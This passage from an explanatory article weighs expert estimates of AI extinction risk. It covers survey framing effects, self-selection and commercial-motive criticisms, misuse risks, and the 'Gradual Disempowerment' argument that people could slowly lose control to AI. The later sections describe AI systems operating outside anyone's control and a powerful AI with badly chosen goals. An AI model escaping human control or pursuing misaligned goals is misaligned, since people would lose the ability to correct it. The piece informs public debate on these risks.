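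The strongest evidence against taking the figures literally is an experiment the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament. When members of the public gave the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 as a percentage, their median was 2 per cent. Another group saw examples of very unlikely events and answered in odds, and its median was about one in 30 million. Experts might be less easily swayed by how the question is asked, but anyone unused to very small probabilities may write "1 per cent" to mean "unlikely".

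Some critics suspect that worried people are more likely to take part in these surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links the debate to effective altruism, a charitable movement whose critics say its interest in speculative dangers distracts from present harms such as discrimination. AI Impacts replies that its invitations did not mention risk. In 2023, researchers who said they had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. This is a good answer to the charge that activists produced the result, but it doesn't show what the 85 per cent of researchers who did not reply think.

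The other common charge is that the warnings serve commercial interests. Security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who calls the doomsday arguments "sci-fi", told the Associated Press, in an article carried by the Los Angeles Times, that they help AI companies recruit. Frightening claims may also make a company's product look powerful to investors. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) raises a third suspicion, that large companies want regulation because it would make it harder for new competitors to emerge.

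*MIT Technology Review* discussed this charge in September. According to Business Today, the magazine accepted that companies benefit from making AI look world-changing, but doubted that warning people about your own product is an obvious way to sell it. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* notes that warnings fill 94 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's share prospectus, including one about a threat to humanity's existence. These warnings are weak evidence of sincerity, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, another of Palisade's interviewees, tells people to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

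Commercial motives may explain why a company publicises its fears, but not why so many outsiders share them. Half of the people who answered the AI Impacts surveys put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and most respondents probably don't work for the leading AI companies or own shares in them.

### The slower dangers

Two contributors to the *MIT Technology Review* discussion differed about extinction. One saw no realistic way for AI to kill everyone with its present capabilities. The other was more cautious, because some developments that people once dismissed as speculation have become plausible. Their views may be compatible, since the first was talking about current systems and the second about how they might develop.

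Many worried researchers expect people to do the harm first. Stuart Russell told AFP that he considers human misuse of AI, such as a terrorist attack, a bigger risk "in the next year or two" than AI acting by itself. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, around 70 per cent of researchers said that dangerous groups getting powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The question was about concern rather than likelihood, so the result does not prove that they think misuse is more probable.

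Loss of control could also be slow. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, uses the term for situations where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The report describes wide disagreement among experts about how likely this is.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI planning an attack. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that need disappears as AI takes over these roles. A state that raises most of its money from automated industries has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some oil-rich governments. Anyone who doesn't hand work to AI risks losing to a competitor who does. Krueger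 told the Los Angeles Times that "we are handing over more and more power" to AI.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that this process could end in extinction if people eventually became unable to secure the food, land and energy they need. A weakness in the argument is that AI systems that reliably did what people wanted could help them notice the problem and keep their influence. But those people would have to agree on what to do, and the ones profiting most from automation might not want to stop it. Unlike a surprise attack, which people don't see in time to respond, gradual disempowerment could happen in full view over decades. People might still fail to stop it because each step would make them a little less able to.
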